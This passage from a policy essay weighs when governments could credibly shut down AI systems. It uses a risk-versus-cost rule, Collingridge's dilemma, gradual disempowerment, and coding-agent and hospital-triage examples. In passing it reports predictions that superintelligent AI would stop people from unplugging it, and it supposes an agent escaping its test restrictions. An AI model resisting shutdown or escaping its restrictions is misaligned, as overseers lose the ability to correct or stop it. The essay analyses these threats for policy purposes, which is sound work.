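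Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a dependent organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, similarly warned the Lords in January 2026 about AI embedded in infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates.

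### Why companies may not believe a threat to switch off

Suppose a certain model could cause a disaster that would do £400 billion of harm, and shutting it down would cost £10 billion. The government sincerely threatens to shut it down if the chance of disaster reaches 2.5%, when the expected harm would equal the cost of a shutdown. Over the next few years, hospitals and banks come to rely on the model, and that cost rises to £100 billion. New evidence then puts the chance of disaster at 10%. A shutdown would prevent £40 billion of expected harm but cost £100 billion, so the government backs down. The developer could have predicted this from the beginning, as lenders predicted that governments would rescue banks that were too big to fail, so the threat would have given it little reason to be careful.

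Politics makes the threat to switch AI off even less believable. The public will see the harm a shutdown causes, such as cancelled medical appointments, but not the disaster it prevents. If ministers are blamed for all of the harm caused and expect credit for only half of the harm prevented, they will wait until the danger is twice the level that would justify a shutdown.

Developers also gain by becoming hard to remove. A customer who can't easily leave has little power over a careless supplier, even if monitoring reveals a problem. In the formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), high switching costs therefore remove a reason for suppliers to reduce risks. A company can become difficult to replace without any bad intentions, just by connecting a useful product to its customers' records and payments.

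Falling share prices would add to the cost of a shutdown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the top AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. A shutdown order that hurt those companies would also reduce the pensions of people who never use AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI is increasingly likely to count as an industry too critical for a government to let fail. But a government can rescue a developer's finances and still keep its model switched off, so the expectation of a bailout doesn't by itself make a shutdown implausible.

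A government can make its threat to shut down a model more credible by paying for fallbacks, which reduce the disruption a shutdown would cause. It could also pass a law that suspends a model automatically after a specified event, so that ministers would have to act to restart it. This would help when ministers are likely to hesitate to order a shutdown, but it would also turn some false alarms into shutdowns.

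The US order of June 2026 showed that a government will sometimes switch off a leading model, but not whether it would do so if hospitals had no substitute for the model.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a new technology easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For AI, this means C is lowest when p and L are hardest to estimate.

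Supporters of a ban can use the dilemma to argue for acting now. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so forbidding it would not interrupt any existing service, such as hospital care. People would miss out on its future benefits, which could be large. Opponents can answer that early rules are based on guesses and may forbid harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

Societies sometimes get rid of technologies they depend on. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans all over the world used them. Drivers have also given up leaded petrol. Manufacturers had substitutes or soon developed them, and both changes took years. These cases suggest that a society could withdraw an AI system gradually, but they give much less reason to think it could stop one the same day.

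Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later. Maintaining fallbacks for AI follows this advice because it keeps C low while officials learn more about the danger, but somebody has to pay for the fallbacks before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

### Losing control without a disaster

The rule assumes that something identifiable might go wrong. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without a disaster or an AI rebellion.

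The argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI does more of this work, people lose some of their leverage. Firms and governments that keep people involved may fall behind competitors that don't, so each has a reason to hand more work to AI. Workers stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the AI more necessary. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some governments funded by oil already do. AI companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the politicians who might restrain them.

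If this is right, officials could apply the shutdown rule correctly every time and still lose control. Each new use of AI might bring a clear benefit and add very little risk, so stopping it would never seem worthwhile, but stopping them all at once would become more and more disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track the overall trend, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

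The Czech researcher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this show societies drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps long before it becomes as powerful as they fear. The campaigns and bills of 2026 support him to some extent, but by early December none of the emergency shutdown powers proposed in the British Parliament or the US Congress had become law. Opponents of a system also need something to replace it with.

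Other critics accept that people may lose influence but doubt that they would be worse off. Aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but many continued to live comfortably. People could similarly live off property and investments in an economy run mostly by AI. That would work only if courts and police kept protecting owners who contributed little, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that protection to weaken.

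### Where the rule is weakest

Nobody knows p. Weather forecasters can check thousands of old forecasts against what happened, but there is no such record for AI disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is a personal judgement.

Officials can still calculate the threshold first. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 20%. In the earlier example, both would recommend a shutdown that cost £2 billion, and neither would recommend one that cost £100 billion. They would disagree if it cost £10 billion. Making a shutdown very cheap therefore also lets officials act without first settling who is right about the risk.

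L is easier to estimate when people could recover from the disaster. For a scenario where AI causes blackouts, *The Loss of Control Playbook* assumes that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the US and EU goes unmet for three months, and values each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. Combined with rough consumption figures, these assumptions give a loss of $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. That range is narrow compared with the disagreement over p.

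Extinction is much harder to fit into the rule. Suppose someone values the loss at £400 trillion, close to the highest figure in the playbook. If a shutdown would prevent 80% of that loss and cost £100 billion, a chance of extinction of about 1 in 3,200 would justify it. Anyone who also counts future generations could choose a value so large that almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. The same arithmetic could justify keeping the AI on if there were a tiny chance that it would prevent extinction from some other cause.

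One way to avoid this is to set a maximum acceptable chance of extinction and measure only smaller losses in money. American nuclear regulators similarly aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. But their engineers can draw on decades of data about failed pumps and valves, and people who evaluate AI have nothing comparable.

Officials should also consider that they can reverse a mistaken shutdown a week later, but not an extinction. This is a good reason to stop first and investigate afterwards, provided the investigation will be quick and the shutdown itself won't kill people.

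False alarms are a problem even when officials follow the rule perfectly. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses an invented workplace that faces a real threat 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a detector that is right 99% of the time would give about ten false alarms for every true one, so the chance of danger after an alarm would be roughly 9%. If stopping an AI cost £10 billion, as in the middle row of the first table, officials should respond to every such alarm, even though about ten in eleven would be false. After a few unnecessary shutdowns, operators might start to delay or look for ways round the orders. If this reduced the share of the loss prevented from 80% to 20%, the threshold would rise to 10%, and a 9% chance of danger would no longer justify a shutdown.

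*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which reconsiders the attack on Pearl Harbor, assumes that no alert is ever false, only premature. Someone certain that superintelligence will eventually escape human control might see AI alerts the same way. For anyone less certain, the assumption hides the harm that mistaken alerts can do. The paper also notes that if issuing alerts had no downside, an analyst would have a reason to issue one immediately. An agency with the power to order shutdowns should therefore have to account for the harm they cause.

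Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A shutdown might delay treatment for patients in Leeds to protect a bank in Toronto. A government that counts only its own citizens will order shutdowns too readily when they harm other countries, and too reluctantly when they benefit them. Developers keep the profits from a risky model while the public carries much of the risk. Compensating people harmed by a shutdown would make it fairer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that developers pay, through insurance, for risks that now fall on taxpayers.

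### How ban supporters and ministers use the same rule

Neither campaigners nor ministers have published a full set of figures, but their arguments suggest very different ones.

| | Supporters of a ban on superintelligence | British ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster (p) | High | Serious but very uncertain |
| Loss (L) | Extinction | Mainly cyberattacks so far, with greater harm possible |
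| Share prevented (e) | High if countries act early and together | Low if Britain acts alone |
| Cost (C) | Moderate, because ordinary AI would remain | High, because Britain would lose growth and better services |

Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. At that probability, even an expensive ban would be worthwhile if it had a reasonable chance of working. Ministers give more weight to the benefits. Baroness Lloyd, for example, told the Lords in January that advanced AI had "transformative potential", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

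The government rejected a shutdown power in September on the grounds, in effect, that C is high and e is low. Those grounds don't require p to be small, which helps explain how Andy Burnham could warn of a tipping point in November without supporting a ban. In the extinction example, if a British shutdown prevented only a thousandth of the loss because development continued abroad, the threshold for p would rise from 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 4. Campaigners might therefore persuade ministers more easily with evidence that other countries would join a ban than with a higher estimate of p.

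Some people think p is too low to justify any of this. Donald Trump, for example, has called existential fears about AI a hoax, according to RTL Today.

The value of e can also change over time. In a debate published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax predicted that superintelligent machines would stop people from unplugging them. If he is right, e would fall almost to zero once such a system existed, and a shutdown would never be justified under the rule, however dangerous the system was. A regulator who waits until a system is running may therefore be too late. The sensible time to compare the risk with the cost is before anyone builds or deploys the system, when refusing permission would still work.

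### A coding agent and a hospital triage system

The first example is a hypothetical agent that writes and changes software for thousands of companies and runs only in its developer's data centres. The developer could stop it easily, and most customers could switch to a competitor. A ten-day stop would cost £300 million. In a disaster, the agent would put a serious security weakness into widely used software, causing £20 billion of damage. If an immediate shutdown would prevent 75% of that damage, it would be justified when the chance of disaster was at least 2%.

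Now suppose nobody notices the problem for a month. Customers have installed the faulty code on their own computers, and stopping the agent would prevent only 10% of the damage, so the threshold rises to 15%. A switch that works in one minute instead of ten would make little difference here, but noticing the problem three weeks earlier could make a very large one.

The other system does triage in hospital emergency departments. It reads symptoms and test results as they arrive and ranks patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The feared disaster is a hidden fault that makes it underrate certain serious illnesses. Here the rule can use deaths instead of money, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same unit.

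Suppose the fault would kill 50 people before staff found it by other means, and an immediate shutdown would save 40 of them. If nurses no longer know how to rank patients themselves, slower and poorer decisions during the shutdown would kill 10 others. Stopping the system would be justified only if the chance of a fault were above 25%. If the nurses had stayed in practice and the shutdown would cause one death, the threshold would be 2.5%. Given evidence of a 10% chance, hospitals whose nurses had stayed in practice should switch the system off, while the others should keep using it.

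### What a regulator could require

A regulator has at least five options for each system.

| Option | Main effect | Coding agent | Triage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse deployment | Prevents dependence but gives up the benefits | If it might evade a shutdown | If it is no better than trained nurses |
| Cap reliance | Slows the growth of C | If one agent dominates the market | Nurses rank some patients without it |
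| Require a fallback | Lowers C | For customers that run essential services | Before hospitals start using it |
| Allow with a shutdown capability | Raises e | Yes, with close monitoring | Only together with a fallback |
| Allow freely | Leaves precautions to companies | Only for versions with very limited access | No |

Refusing deployment is most attractive when a later shutdown would probably fail. Refusing an ordinary coding agent would sacrifice a useful product to prevent a risk that the regulator could handle with less drastic measures. If the agent had escaped its restrictions during tests, however, losing the product would be minor compared with the risk.

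A cap could limit how much of a task people give to AI, or how much of a market one company serves. In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI preserved 92% more of their ability when the AI was very capable. Because this is only a model result, hospitals should test their own nurses instead of relying on that figure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests obligations that increase with a company's importance to society, and support for new competitors. These obligations could make the developer of a dominant coding agent pay for some of the dependence it creates. But if the triage system really is better than nurses, a strict cap means worse care every day for the patients whom nurses triage without it.

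A fallback requirement lets everyone use the system while keeping a shutdown manageable. It suits the triage system best, because competition won't ensure that nurses are trained for an emergency. Most of the coding agent's customers already have other agents to choose from, so a general requirement would mostly add paperwork. A water company that relied on the agent for urgent repairs would be an exception.

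A shutdown capability is useful for the coding agent as long as the developer also monitors what the agent does and can quickly cancel its access to customers' systems. If a hospital had no fallback, officials would be able to shut its AI system down but would be afraid to do so. Allowing a system without restrictions is the easiest option at first, and it makes sense when the system can do little damage, as with an agent that only suggests code for a person to check.

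The regulator can't always treat the two systems separately, because both might run on the same model. Suppose a fault in the model requires stopping both, and the government values the harm from stopping triage nationwide at £3 billion. The total cost of the shutdown rises from £300 million to £3.3 billion, and the threshold for stopping the coding agent immediately rises from 2% to 22%. If hospitals had kept enough trained nurses to reduce the harm from stopping triage to £300 million, the threshold would be 4%.
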